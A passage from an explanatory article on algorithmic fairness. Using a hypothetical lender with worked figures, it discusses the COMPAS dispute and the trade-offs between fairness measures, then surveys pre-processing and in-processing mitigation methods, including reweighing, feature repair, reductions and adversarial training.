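| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because it satisfied predictive parity, as *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* recounts. ProPublica's counts do give similar predictive values for the two groups.

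Other researchers objected to parts of ProPublica's method, but the two sides didn't mainly disagree about the counts. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the critics had found that COMPAS violated balance for both classes, and its defenders had found that it was calibrated. Because the base rates differed (51% and 39%) and prediction was imperfect, any calibrated tool had to violate balance for at least one class. Chouldechova, quoted in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), concluded that calibration can "lead to considerable disparate impact when recidivism prevalence differs across groups".

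Her identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap follows from the base rates. If COMPAS had flagged 62% of those who were arrested again and had a predictive value of 61% in both groups, which are roughly the midpoints of the real figures, the false positive rates would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The gap would have been 16 points instead of the actual 21, so most of it would have remained even with equal predictive values and true positive rates.

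That calculation doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The base rates measure arrests, so some of the 12-point difference between them may come from differences in policing, and a tool perfectly calibrated to arrests reproduces that part in its scores. No one can tell from the data how large that part is, but the data are still a standard teaching example, for instance in the tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness*.

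### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

The second of the four dilemmas in the preprint by Caton and Haas is between individual and group fairness. They write that measures usually emphasize one or the other "but cannot combine both", and they cite two works. Chouldechova's paper compares group measures with each other, and a 2018 article by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues is about whether algorithms should use race. Caton and Haas may have meant the 2016 theorem, which is listed nearby in their bibliography, but it also compares groups, so their statement needs separate support. In 2025 Caton cited the same two works for a milder statement, that improving one fairness measure often worsens another.

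*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* argues that adjusting a trained classifier's outputs to make them independent of group membership can violate Dwork's condition. If the outputs differ between groups, the adjustment has to use group membership, because otherwise the difference would remain. Some people in different groups who had the same original output therefore end up with different ones. If they also have identical records, the distance between them is zero, and no value of λ can satisfy the condition.

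The lender is in a similar position. To approve 500 people in B, it would have to accept 300 it now refuses, whose average chance of repaying is 5%. It would still refuse people in A whose average chance is 20%, and they could reasonably ask why.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the distance between two people does not depend on their groups. Binns rejects that assumption. In one of his examples, a college concludes that applicants from a disadvantaged group lose an average of 100 points on the SAT because of adversity. It then treats an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to one from the other group who scored 1,600. Admitting both satisfies individual fairness and moves the college towards statistical parity. Dwork and her colleagues had earlier mentioned adding points in this way.

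In Binns's view, the underlying disagreement is about why the groups differ. Someone who blames unjust conditions can choose statistical parity or an adjusted distance, while someone who thinks the difference comes from people's own choices can choose calibration or an unadjusted distance. Measures conflict when they reflect different views of the cause, even when both are group measures, as happened over COMPAS. Binns also gives the example of a bank where women have repaid less often than men. If clerks had been more lenient about men's deadlines, the bank should correct for it, and a man who objects to then losing a loan to a "less qualified" woman is really disputing the claim that the clerks favoured men.

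This is a good answer to the claim that the two kinds of fairness conflict in principle, but some practical conflicts remain. If the college believes that adversity lowers scores by 100 points and the groups are 150 points apart, its adjusted distance still leads to unequal admission rates, and the college must choose between the two measures. They agree only if the adjustment accounts for the whole gap. Binns accepts that agreeing on such assumptions is politically and empirically difficult, and that no clear procedure exists for setting the distances.

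He also warns that the word "individual" can mislead, because a model that satisfies Dwork's condition still gives the same answer to everyone with the same record. Neither kind of measure ensures that a lender considers an applicant's particular circumstances. That would require a person who can look at facts outside the record.

Individual and group fairness can sometimes be combined. Exact statistical parity conflicts with individual fairness based on a distance that ignores groups whenever the classifier's outputs differ between groups. But the 2026 review describes many methods that pursue both aims short of exact parity, usually with a separate weight on each, and reports that some settings improve both. Individual fairness can also produce group fairness, for example when the gap between groups comes mostly from inconsistent treatment of similar people.

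### Who bears the errors

Because arithmetic can't settle which measure to use, it helps to ask who is harmed by each kind of mistake. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant loses a loan. When it approves someone who defaults, the lender loses money, and the borrower may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. In court, a false positive can lead to the jailing of a defendant who would not have committed a crime if released, while a false negative harms the victim of a later crime.

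Equal opportunity suits the lender if the main worry is people who deserve a loan and don't get one, though selective labels make it hard to measure. In court, the same measure, equal true positive rates, means that the tool flags the same share of future reoffenders in each group, which doesn't protect defendants who wouldn't reoffend. To protect them, a court needs equal false positive rates, which Bian and You list as predictive equality. Kleinberg and his colleagues argue for this measure on the grounds that people in the higher-scoring group who don't reoffend have done nothing to earn their higher scores.

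Equalized odds makes most sense when both kinds of mistake hurt the people being assessed, as in medicine, where a false negative leaves a patient untreated and a false positive leads to treatment the patient doesn't need. But the lender could meet this measure and harm the group it was supposed to help. Raising B's false positive rate from 5% to 20% means lending to 120 more people in B who will default, which could ruin their credit. Lowering A's rate instead avoids this, but the lender will then probably also refuse some people in A who would have repaid.

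Calibration and predictive parity mainly help the person who acts on a model's output. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in group A but 50% in group B, a loan officer who knows this has a reason to treat the groups differently, as Kleinberg and his colleagues point out. Predictive parity is also easy to check, since selective labels don't affect it.

But calibration alone does little to protect people. Suppose the lender gives everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2. Each score equals the group's repayment rate, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.4, the lender approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B, including the 200 people in B who would repay.

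Philosophers haven't settled how much weight calibration deserves. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, treat the choice between calibration and equal error rates as a moral question and examine arguments for each. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that when base rates differ, it is sometimes right to equalize false positive and false negative rates even if doing so worsens calibration. Its author is confident that we should judge algorithms as we judge ordinary discrimination in the job market, but less sure how to resolve the conflict between the measures.

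Statistical parity is most justified when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, or when the difference in base rates is the injustice to be corrected. It requires no outcome data, which Bargh and colleagues give as a reason it is popular in law and professional practice. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on it. In the lender's case, only 40 of the 800 people refused in B would repay, so if the lender approved 300 more of them to match A, at least 260 would default. That number would be lower if the lender had been recording defaults more harshly in B than in A.

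## Changing the training data

Pre-processing suits a lender that can edit its records but can't change the algorithm that learns from them, perhaps because it bought the software. The edited data can go into any standard training program. Several of the methods also need each applicant's group only during training, so the lender doesn't have to ask new applicants which group they belong to. But as Caton and Haas point out, the lender has no direct control over what the algorithm optimizes, so it has to check on unedited records whether the trained classifier is fairer.

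In the examples below, the lender trains a new classifier on its records of the 2,000 applicants, and we again assume the lender knows who would have repaid.

### Reweighing

Reweighing, which Amsterdam used in its attempt to build a fair welfare screening model, leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, calculate a record's weight from its group and its label:

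weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Half of the lender's records come from group A, and 35% of all applicants would repay, so we would expect 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of the records to be repayers from A. The actual share is 25%, so the weight is 17.5 / 25 = 0.7.

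| Records | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 500 | 17.5% | 25% | 0.7 | 350 |
| A, would default | 500 | 32.5% | 25% | 1.3 | 650 |
| B, would repay | 200 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, would default | 800 | 32.5% | 40% | 0.8125 | 650 |

Both weighted base rates are now 35%. During training, a mistake about someone from B who repays counts 2.5 times as much as the same mistake about someone from A who repays.

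This works perfectly in the city with two districts, where 44% of northerners and 26% of southerners would repay. The weights bring the repayment rate to 35% in both districts, so the classifier no longer benefits from knowing the district, which was useful only as a proxy for the group.

Income is a harder case, because it can predict repayment within each group as well. Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant's income is high or low:

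| Income | Would repay in A | Would repay in B | Both groups, unweighted | Both groups, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 78% |
| Low | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 11% | 11% |

If the lender requires a 40% chance of repayment, it approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, with or without the weights, so the selection rates stay at 50% and 20%. Reweighing equalizes the base rates in the training data, but the selection rates also depend on the applicants' other characteristics, and high incomes are more common in A. Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on corrected data is "likely" to discriminate less.

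Weights can also have little effect on powerful models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weighting the common measures of error doesn't change what a model finally learns if it can separate the classes perfectly, and that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. Weights make some mistakes count more than others, and a model that classifies every training record correctly has no mistakes left to weight.

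Caton and Haas also warn of instability. If only 20 of B's 1,000 applicants would repay, each of those 20 would get a weight of 13, and a few unusual people among them could shift the whole classifier.

### Recent studies of reweighing

The weights raise the apparent base rate in one group and lower it in the other, which may leave some people worse off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this harm in simulated data with accurate labels. They were thinking of medical predictions, where a false negative is a missed case. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the people, and 13.5% of its members were true cases, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighing raised the minority's false negative rate by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members.

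The gap in false negative rates between the groups narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only accuracy wouldn't notice this shift. The pattern held for six types of classifier.

The smaller group loses more partly because the weights change its base rate more. They set both groups' rates to the overall 10.7%, which lowers the minority's from 13.5% and raises the majority's from 10%.

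Whether reweighing is harmful depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth. If women in a minority have it more often and the records are accurate, reweighing hides some of their cases. If doctors screen those women less often, the records may show too few cases, and reweighing partly corrects the error. The formula uses only the recorded labels, so its weights don't depend on whether those labels are accurate.

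Like Kamiran and Calders, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, gave one weight to each combination of group and label, but they chose the values with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates found so far. Across 11 datasets, Kamiran and Calders's weights produced trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness that did not differ significantly from those with no weighting. The evolved weights beat both on 10 datasets when the goals were accuracy and equal selection rates, but on only two when the goals were accuracy and similar false negative rates.

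The comparison somewhat favours the evolved weights. In each run, the genetic algorithm tried 1,000 sets of weights. The standard formula gave only one set, which the researchers tested with 1,000 random starting points. Their scoring also rewarded a wide range of trade-offs.

Saini and colleagues warn that reweighing can bring selection rates closer together without anyone gaining an approval. In their invented example of six people, a model first approves neither of the two people in one group and three of the four in the other. After reweighing, it approves one of those four and still nobody in the first group. The gap shrinks from 75 to 25 percentage points, and accuracy stays at 67%.

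Another refinement, *LiLAW* (2025), ignores group membership and adjusts each record's weight during training according to how hard the record is to classify. On census income data, most of the gaps between groups shrank. Such narrowing can be expected only where a group's disadvantage makes its members harder to classify.

### Relabelling and altering other values

Kamiran and Calders also proposed changing the labels, which they call "massaging" the data. They first train a preliminary model to score everyone's chance of belonging to the positive class. The lender would then take the recorded defaulters in B with the highest scores and mark them as repayers, and mark the same number of A's lowest-scoring repayers as defaulters. The number of people to change in each group is the gap in base rates times the sizes of both groups, divided by the total:

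0.3 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 150

Afterwards each group has 350 people recorded as having repaid, and the total is still 700. Choosing people near the decision boundary limits the loss of accuracy, because the model's predictions for them were the least certain.

*Pre-processing Algorithms*, an introduction to such techniques, interprets relabelling as an attempt to correct historical bias. That makes sense when the label is somebody's past judgement, such as whether a company hired an applicant. But if the label accurately records whether people repaid, the lender has put 300 false entries in its data. If the lender had recorded defaults too harshly in B, some of the changes would be corrections. Even then, the preliminary model was trained on the same records, so it might select the wrong people to relabel.

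Kamiran and Calders describe another technique that relabels people only when similar people in the other group were treated differently. They thought its results might be easier to defend legally, but didn't know whether the technique would produce a fair classifier.

Correcting the data affects some algorithms more than others. Kamiran and Calders found that decision trees and other algorithms that are sensitive to small changes in the data ended up with smaller gaps between groups but lost more accuracy. Caton and Haas note that altering the labels can make some classifiers worse.

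Perturbation changes values other than the label. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) randomly choose people with the favourable label from the advantaged group and record them as members of the disadvantaged group, until group and label are no longer correlated. The lender would move 231 of A's 500 repayers into B, leaving 269 repayers among 769 people in A and 431 among 1,231 in B, which is 35% in both groups.

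Across ten prediction tasks and six types of model, this method reduced the gap in selection rates by an average of 57%. A second version searches for the best number of people to move, to compensate for proxies among the other variables. Both versions change only the recorded group, so they have no effect on a classifier that doesn't use it as an input.

### Resampling and separate models

Some algorithms can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders copy some records and drop others until the counts match the weighted numbers, which for the lender means 350 repayers and 650 defaulters in each group. Uniform sampling chooses the records at random. Preferential sampling chooses those nearest the decision boundary, on the theory that past discrimination affected these people most. The lender would make these changes:

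- Copy the 150 repayers in B who look riskiest, and drop the 150 repayers in A who look riskiest.
- Copy the 150 defaulters in A who look safest, and drop the 150 defaulters in B who look safest.

In a test on American census data, a decision tree predicted which people had high incomes. Preferential sampling reduced the gap between the shares of men and women given that prediction from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

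However, copies add no new information, and the dropped records are borderline cases, which can greatly help a classifier learn where to draw the line. Other methods create artificial records. Xiao and colleagues tested two of them and found that when the methods corrected for one attribute, such as sex, the gap in selection rates for another, such as race, roughly doubled on average. Changing the recorded group had almost no effect on the gap for the other attribute.

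Caton and Haas also count training a separate model for each group as a form of sampling. The lender would split its records and train one classifier on A and another on B. This can help when the same fact means different things in each group. For example, a short credit history might signal risk in A but be normal in B because banks used to refuse B's members.

Separate models are meant to be accurate within each group, not to equalize selection rates. If both were perfect, the lender would still approve 50% of A and 20% of B. The lender also needs to know each new applicant's group to choose the right model. A model trained on too small a group can be less accurate and less fair, and a few outliers can distort it. Some researchers let a clustering algorithm form the groups, but they still have to make sure each group is large enough.

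### Repairing a feature

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, start from the idea that decisions can't favour a group if nobody can work out people's group from the data used to make the decisions. They turn this into a test based on the American regulators' threshold of 0.8 for the ratio of selection rates. For example, a lender that approves 20% of group B and 25% of group A is exactly at the threshold. Anyone who guessed that approved people belong to A and refused people to B would be wrong about 75% of A and 20% of B, an average of 47.5% across the two groups.

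If the lender approved a larger share of A, the average error would be lower. So if every method of guessing applicants' groups from the data has an average error above 47.5%, no classifier that uses those data and approves 20% of B can fall below the threshold. The lender's data fail this test, because guessing from its approvals alone misclassifies 50% of A and 20% of B, an average error of 35%.

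To repair the data, Feldman and colleagues match quantiles. They find each person's percentile within their own group, then replace the value with the median of the groups' values at that percentile. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Suppose the 75th percentile of a credit score is 700 in A and 640 in B. Full repair gives 670 to an applicant at that percentile in either group. Partial repair moves each value only some of the way:

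repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the applicant from A gets 685 and the one from B gets 655. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group. After full repair, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so an applicant's score no longer indicates their group.

The method assumes that people at the same percentile of their groups should count as equals. The repair corrects the 60-point difference if it came from unfair treatment by earlier lenders, but destroys useful information if it reflects a real difference in the chance of repayment. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the accuracy among actual positives and among actual negatives. Full repair reduced it from about 74% to 72% on census data about income, but from about 72% to 50% on German credit data, which is no better than guessing.

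Repairing features one at a time can also leave their combination as a proxy for the group. Suppose that after the repair, half of each group has a high income and half has high savings. In group A, the people with high incomes also have high savings, while in group B they have low savings. Neither feature alone helps predict the group, but the two together identify it perfectly. A classifier that approved people whose income and savings were both high or both low would approve everyone in A and nobody in B. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) instead repairs five numerical features together.

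Categories with no natural order, such as occupation, have no percentiles, so Feldman and colleagues left those columns out. Missing values have no percentiles either, and Caton and Haas report that many researchers delete incomplete records. This could remove mostly people from B if they have shorter credit histories. The census test avoided this problem only because all its missing values were in columns that Feldman and colleagues had already left out.

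A lender that uses repaired scores must also know each new applicant's group, because the repair depends on the applicant's percentile within that group. The method in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) also requires knowing the applicant's group, since it keeps an existing classifier and alters only the features of applicants from the disadvantaged group before classifying them.

### Fair representations

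A learned fair representation replaces the original features with new variables. An algorithm searches for variables that help predict repayment but contain as little information as possible about each person's group. Richard Zemel and colleagues combined this aim with Dwork's idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. Other researchers train a second model to guess the group from the new variables, and revise the variables when it succeeds.

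These methods assume that removing information about the group won't remove too much of what predicts repayment. When base rates differ, some loss is unavoidable. If the new variables reveal nothing about the group, any rule based on them approves the same share of A and B. A lender that approved 35% of each group would have to refuse at least 150 people in A who would repay and approve at least 150 in B who would default.

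The removal may also be incomplete, since a stronger model might still infer an applicant's group even if the one used in training could not. Caton and Haas warn that transformed data may retain hidden links to proxies, and that training with a second model is often unstable. The new variables are hard to interpret, so the lender might be unable to tell a refused applicant which facts counted against them.

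### Causal repair of the data

Kamiran and Calders recognized that removing the whole gap between groups can be too strict. In their view, a car insurer may refuse more men than women if men's past accidents explain the difference. Causal repair builds this kind of judgement into the data. Someone first draws a graph of which variables influence which, and decides which variables are acceptable reasons for a difference between groups. An algorithm then adds, changes or removes records until people who match on those variables have the same chance of a positive label in both groups.

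Suppose the lender accepts differences that come from income. In the earlier table, 80% of applicants with high incomes would repay in both groups, so those records can stay as they are. Among applicants with low incomes, 20% would repay in A and 5% in B. Changing 46 labels in each group would bring both rates to 10.8%. The overall base rates would then be 45% in A and 25% in B, because the repair does not remove the gap due to income.

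Someone who thinks the income gap is unjust would reject that result and might prefer reweighing, which makes both base rates 35%. The quality of the repair depends on the graph and the choice of acceptable variables. According to Caton and Haas, classifiers trained on repaired data stayed fairer on new cases in early tests, but the repair took a lot of computing power. They also cite criticism that researchers had paid too little attention to how people would use these methods in practice.

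## Changing how the model is trained

In-processing changes the training procedure to look for a model that is both accurate and fair, without changing the training data. Researchers use it more than any other approach. Of the 341 publications Hort and colleagues gathered, 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, and some used more than one.

The lender usually needs access to the training program. Caton and Haas point out that someone must be able to change or replace the function the program optimizes, which isn't always possible. Some methods work only with certain kinds of model, and it can be hard to find out which kinds. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the documentation of 20 methods in five software toolkits. For two in-processing methods in the toolkit AIF360, only a reader with advanced knowledge of fairness research could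 work out which models they support.

### A penalty for unfairness

The simplest method adds a penalty to the quantity that the training procedure minimizes:

error + λ × unfairness

The lender chooses λ. Its current classifier misclassifies 280 of 2,000 applicants, an error of 0.14, and its selection rates for the groups differ by 0.30. Suppose another model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10. The lender could also refuse everyone, which would close the gap but misclassify all 700 people who would repay, an error of 0.35.

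| λ | Current model | Model with the smaller gap | Refusing everyone | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Current model |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Smaller gap |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Refusing everyone |

The model with the smaller gap beats the current one once λ exceeds 0.3. At that value, the lender accepts six more mistakes among its 2,000 applicants for each percentage point it takes off the gap. Whether that trade-off is reasonable is a value judgment that can't be settled with data. The formula also treats refusing a repayer and approving a defaulter as equally bad, which is a second value judgment and easier to miss.

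The formula also doesn't account for how the gap closes. The lender could get the model with the smaller gap by refusing 200 of the 500 people it now approves in A, chosen at random. About 160 of them would have repaid and 40 would have defaulted, so the lender would make 120 more mistakes, bringing the error to 0.20, and nobody in B would gain a loan. If the lender instead approved 200 more people in B, only about 10 would repay, and the error would be 0.23. The penalty therefore favours refusing people in A over approving more people in B, whatever the value of λ.

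In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found something similar in image classifiers. Existing fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making the classifiers perform worse for every group, with the largest drops for the groups on which the classifiers had performed best.

### Replacing the yes-or-no count

Selection rates are difficult to put in the formula because many training programs improve a model in small steps, calculating which slight change in its settings would reduce the total. A slight change usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the selection rates stay the same and provide no basis for choosing the next step. Researchers therefore replace the count of approvals with a smooth "surrogate", calculated from each applicant's distance above or below the cut-off.

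One popular surrogate for the gap in approval rates is the difference between the groups' average signed distances from the cut-off. Suppose half of a lender's applicants in group A are one unit above the cut-off and half are one unit below. In group B, 20% are four units above and 80% are one unit below. Both averages are zero, so the penalty is zero, although the lender approves 50% of A and 20% of B.

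Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace much of this mismatch to people far from the cut-off, like the 20% in B. In census income data and the COMPAS data, such people made up more than 5% of cases, and the classifier gave nearly all of them the positive prediction. To correct this, they use an S-shaped curve to turn each distance into a number between 0 and 1, so that nobody can count for more than one approval. In the example, the measured gap is 9 percentage points with a standard S-curve and 29 with one five times as steep, close to the true 30. But a very steep curve is almost flat except near the cut-off, which brings back the original obstacle.

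Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that many surrogates fail in this way, and that a model can satisfy one and still be "surprisingly unfair". According to *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), more faithful surrogates tend to produce models that place many people almost exactly on the cut-off, where a small disturbance can break statistical parity.

A lender can detect the mismatch by calculating the actual selection rates after training. Because λ now multiplies the surrogate, a value of 0.3 no longer means six mistakes per percentage point.

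### Constraints and the reductions approach

The lender can limit the gap to at most 0.10, for example, and minimize error within that limit, instead of adding a penalty for unfairness. Huang and Vishnoi (2019) note in *Stable and Fair Classification* that the penalty version of their problem has the same solution for some value of λ. Choosing the limit is still a value judgment, but a limit on the gap is easier to explain than a value of λ.

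Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to impose such limits without opening up the training program. It only has to accept different costs for different mistakes. The name comes from reducing one hard problem to a series of ordinary ones. They describe the method as a game between two parts of the algorithm: a learner, which picks a classifier, and a second player, which sets a price λ on breaking the limit. The learner tries to make this quantity small, and the price setter tries to make it large:

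error + λ × (A's selection rate − B's selection rate − 0.10)

Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm converts the current price into a surcharge for approving anyone in A and an equal discount for approving anyone in B.
2. The learner trains a classifier that minimizes the total cost.
3. The price setter raises the price if the gap is above 0.10 and lowers it if the gap is below.

(A second constraint, with its own price, keeps B from getting more than 10 points ahead.)

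Suppose the lender's information only sorts each group into good risks, whom it now approves, and poor risks. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the surcharge for the lender's two equal groups is 2λ. Approving a good risk in A then has an average loss of 0.2 + 2λ, since a fifth of them default, and refusing one has an average loss of 0.8. The learner therefore approves all the good risks in A until λ passes 0.3, then refuses them all. Selection rates are then 0% in A and 20% in B, so λ falls and the learner goes back to approving the good risks in A.

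A mixture of the two classifiers can have a gap of 10 points, although neither does alone. If the lender uses the current classifier for 60% of applicants, chosen at random, and the harsher one for the other 40%, it approves 30% of A and 20% of B. The error is 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.20, so this is the model with the smaller gap from the penalty example. The method returns a randomized classifier because a mixture can reach combinations of error and fairness that no single classifier can.

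The drawback of randomizing is that two applicants with identical records can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many weights on the fairness constraint and lets the lender pick one. Here the lender could choose only between a gap of 30 points in A's favour and one of 20 in B's, though real data have finer gradations of risk and would usually allow choices in between. In their tests, the grid search did about as well on new data as the randomized version. It requires too much computation when there are more groups, because four groups already require a search over three weights for statistical parity and six for equalized odds.

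The method needs each applicant's group only during training, which is convenient but can hurt the people it is meant to help. If the lender's classifier can't use the group, it has to treat good risks in A and B alike. To bring the gap in approval rates down to 10 points, it would give every good risk a one-in-three chance of a loan. It would approve 17% of A and 7% of B, with an error of 0.28. The chance of a loan for an applicant in B who would repay would fall from 80% to 27%.

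The method of Agarwal and colleagues can handle statistical parity, equalized odds and several other measures, but not predictive parity or calibration. The last two compare people who received the same output, and who those people are changes with each new classifier.

### Fairness that doesn't carry over to new applicants

A model can meet its limit on the training records and break it on new ones. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns to expect slight violations, because training fits the constraint to the quirks of one sample. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of model, the possible violation shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of relevant records. In B, the relevant records are all 1,000 applicants for selection rates but only the 200 repayers for true positive rates, so the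 possible violation is more than twice as large for true positive rates.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the problem in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, with sex as the protected attribute. With every method they tried, the networks were less fair on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training records. Some fairness penalties doubled this gap compared with ordinary training.

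The failure can be severe when group membership is known for few people. *FRAPPE* (2023) describes training on census income data with a penalty for unequal false positive rates, when only 0.1% of the training records included group membership. The gap in these rates vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data.

When a large network classifies every training record correctly, its error rate is zero for every group, so there are no unequal error rates to penalize and no mistakes to weight. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which stronger fairness constraints reduced accuracy further but still didn't make the networks much fairer on new data.

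One remedy is to enforce the constraint on a separate set of records not used to fit the model. Another is to balance the groups. Laakom and colleagues drew half of each batch, the small set of records processed at one time in training, from each sex. With 2,500 training records, this cut one method's statistical parity gap on new data from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3, and another's from 9.8 to 0.8. A third method's gap fell only from 13.6 to 12.6. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which parity carries over reliably to new data only if the model doesn't depend too closely on its training sample and no group is a vanishingly small share of the population.

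A model may look fair on one test set by chance. Huang and Vishnoi cite an experiment in which researchers split the census data at random ten times and retrained the models each time. For one constrained method, a measure comparing men's and women's selection rates had a standard deviation of 4.1%. If a lender's ratio of selection rates averaged 0.84 and varied that much, it would fall below the American regulators' threshold of 0.8 in about one split in six.

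Huang and Vishnoi added a second penalty, on the complexity of the model, which limits how much any single record can change it. The standard deviation fell to about 1%. Two models trained on different random samples disagreed on an average of 70 people in the test set before the change and 25 after it.

Random splits don't test for systematic errors in the records. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) added such errors to training data by removing people from a group or corrupting its labels. The reductions approach remained stable in both prediction error and equalized odds. Ordinary logistic regression, with no fairness method, was also fairly stable.

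### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, one model, the predictor, learns to predict repayment while a second, the adversary, learns to guess the applicant's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can't do better than it would without the output, the output contains no usable information about the group. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train both models at once. Their basic objectives are:

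- Predictor: minimize prediction loss − α × adversary's loss
- Adversary: minimize adversary's loss

"Loss" is a smooth measure of error, and α has the same role as λ. Zhang and colleagues also remove any part of each predictor step that would help the adversary.

The adversary's inputs determine which measure the training enforces. For statistical parity, the adversary gets only the predictor's output. For equalized odds, it also gets the true outcome. In the lender example, an adversary given only whether applicants would repay can predict their group correctly 65% of the time, by assigning repayers to A and defaulters to B. If it is also given the lender's decisions, it can assign approved defaulters to A, which raises its accuracy to 68%. This three-point gain reflects the unequal false positive rates. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on repayers, and the lender's decisions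 don't improve its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the equalized odds version on the census data, where the positive class is people who earn more than $50,000.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The rates nearly matched afterwards, and accuracy fell slightly. But the model still missed 263 high-earning women, down from 265, and it missed 222 more high-earning men than before. As with the lender's penalty, the gap in false negative rates narrowed mostly because results got worse for the better-served group.

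Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". Ordinary training has a fixed goal, but here each model's updates change the other's goal. In a toy version, the predictor chooses a number x to lower x × y while the adversary chooses y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both update at once in steps of 0.1 times the slope, the point (x, y) circles the balance point and ends each step about 0.5% further from it.

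The weight α is also difficult to set. If it is too low, the adversary has little effect on the predictor, and if it is too high, the predictor can lose its ability to predict repayment. Zhang and colleagues' early models got stuck at solutions closer to statistical parity than to equalized odds. To fix this, they had to raise α gradually and shrink the predictor's steps. Their proof that the method produces a fair model assumes that training converges and that the losses have a mathematically convenient shape, which they acknowledge is untrue of most neural networks. Caton and Haas add that training can be particularly unreliable when the protected attribute is known for only a few people.

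Some failures are obvious because the losses swing back and forth or the predictions become useless. A weak adversary is harder to notice, but the lender can check for one by training a new, stronger model to guess the group from the finished predictor's output, and by comparing the actual error rates on new records.

### Learning fairness from feedback

The methods above learn from a fixed set of records. Bandit methods keep learning as they make decisions. A lender using one would approve some applicants, observe who repays, and update its estimates before the next decision. It would sometimes have to lend to people it knows little about to learn more.

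Caton and Haas describe two notions of fairness in this work. Meritocratic fairness ignores groups and forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. Subjective fairness applies to every period of the process, so the lender can't justify unfair decisions in the first month with fairer ones later. Some researchers start from the idea that people may recognize unfairness without being able to define it. Their algorithms learn from a person who points out unfair decisions.

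Under a strict meritocratic rule, the lender can't prefer one applicant until it has good evidence that they are the better risk, so its early decisions may be close to random. An algorithm that relies on a reviewer's objections can't correct an injustice the reviewer overlooks.

Caton and Haas wrote in 2020 that papers on fair bandits offered proofs but generally lacked evaluation on specific data. Two years later, this work was still a small part of the literature on classifiers. Hort and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2022, mention bandits only in a list of models for which researchers had adjusted the training. In 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues addressed the same problem of learning from one's own decisions with an algorithm for lending with selective labels, but its tests were still partly simulated.

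## Changing the model's outputs

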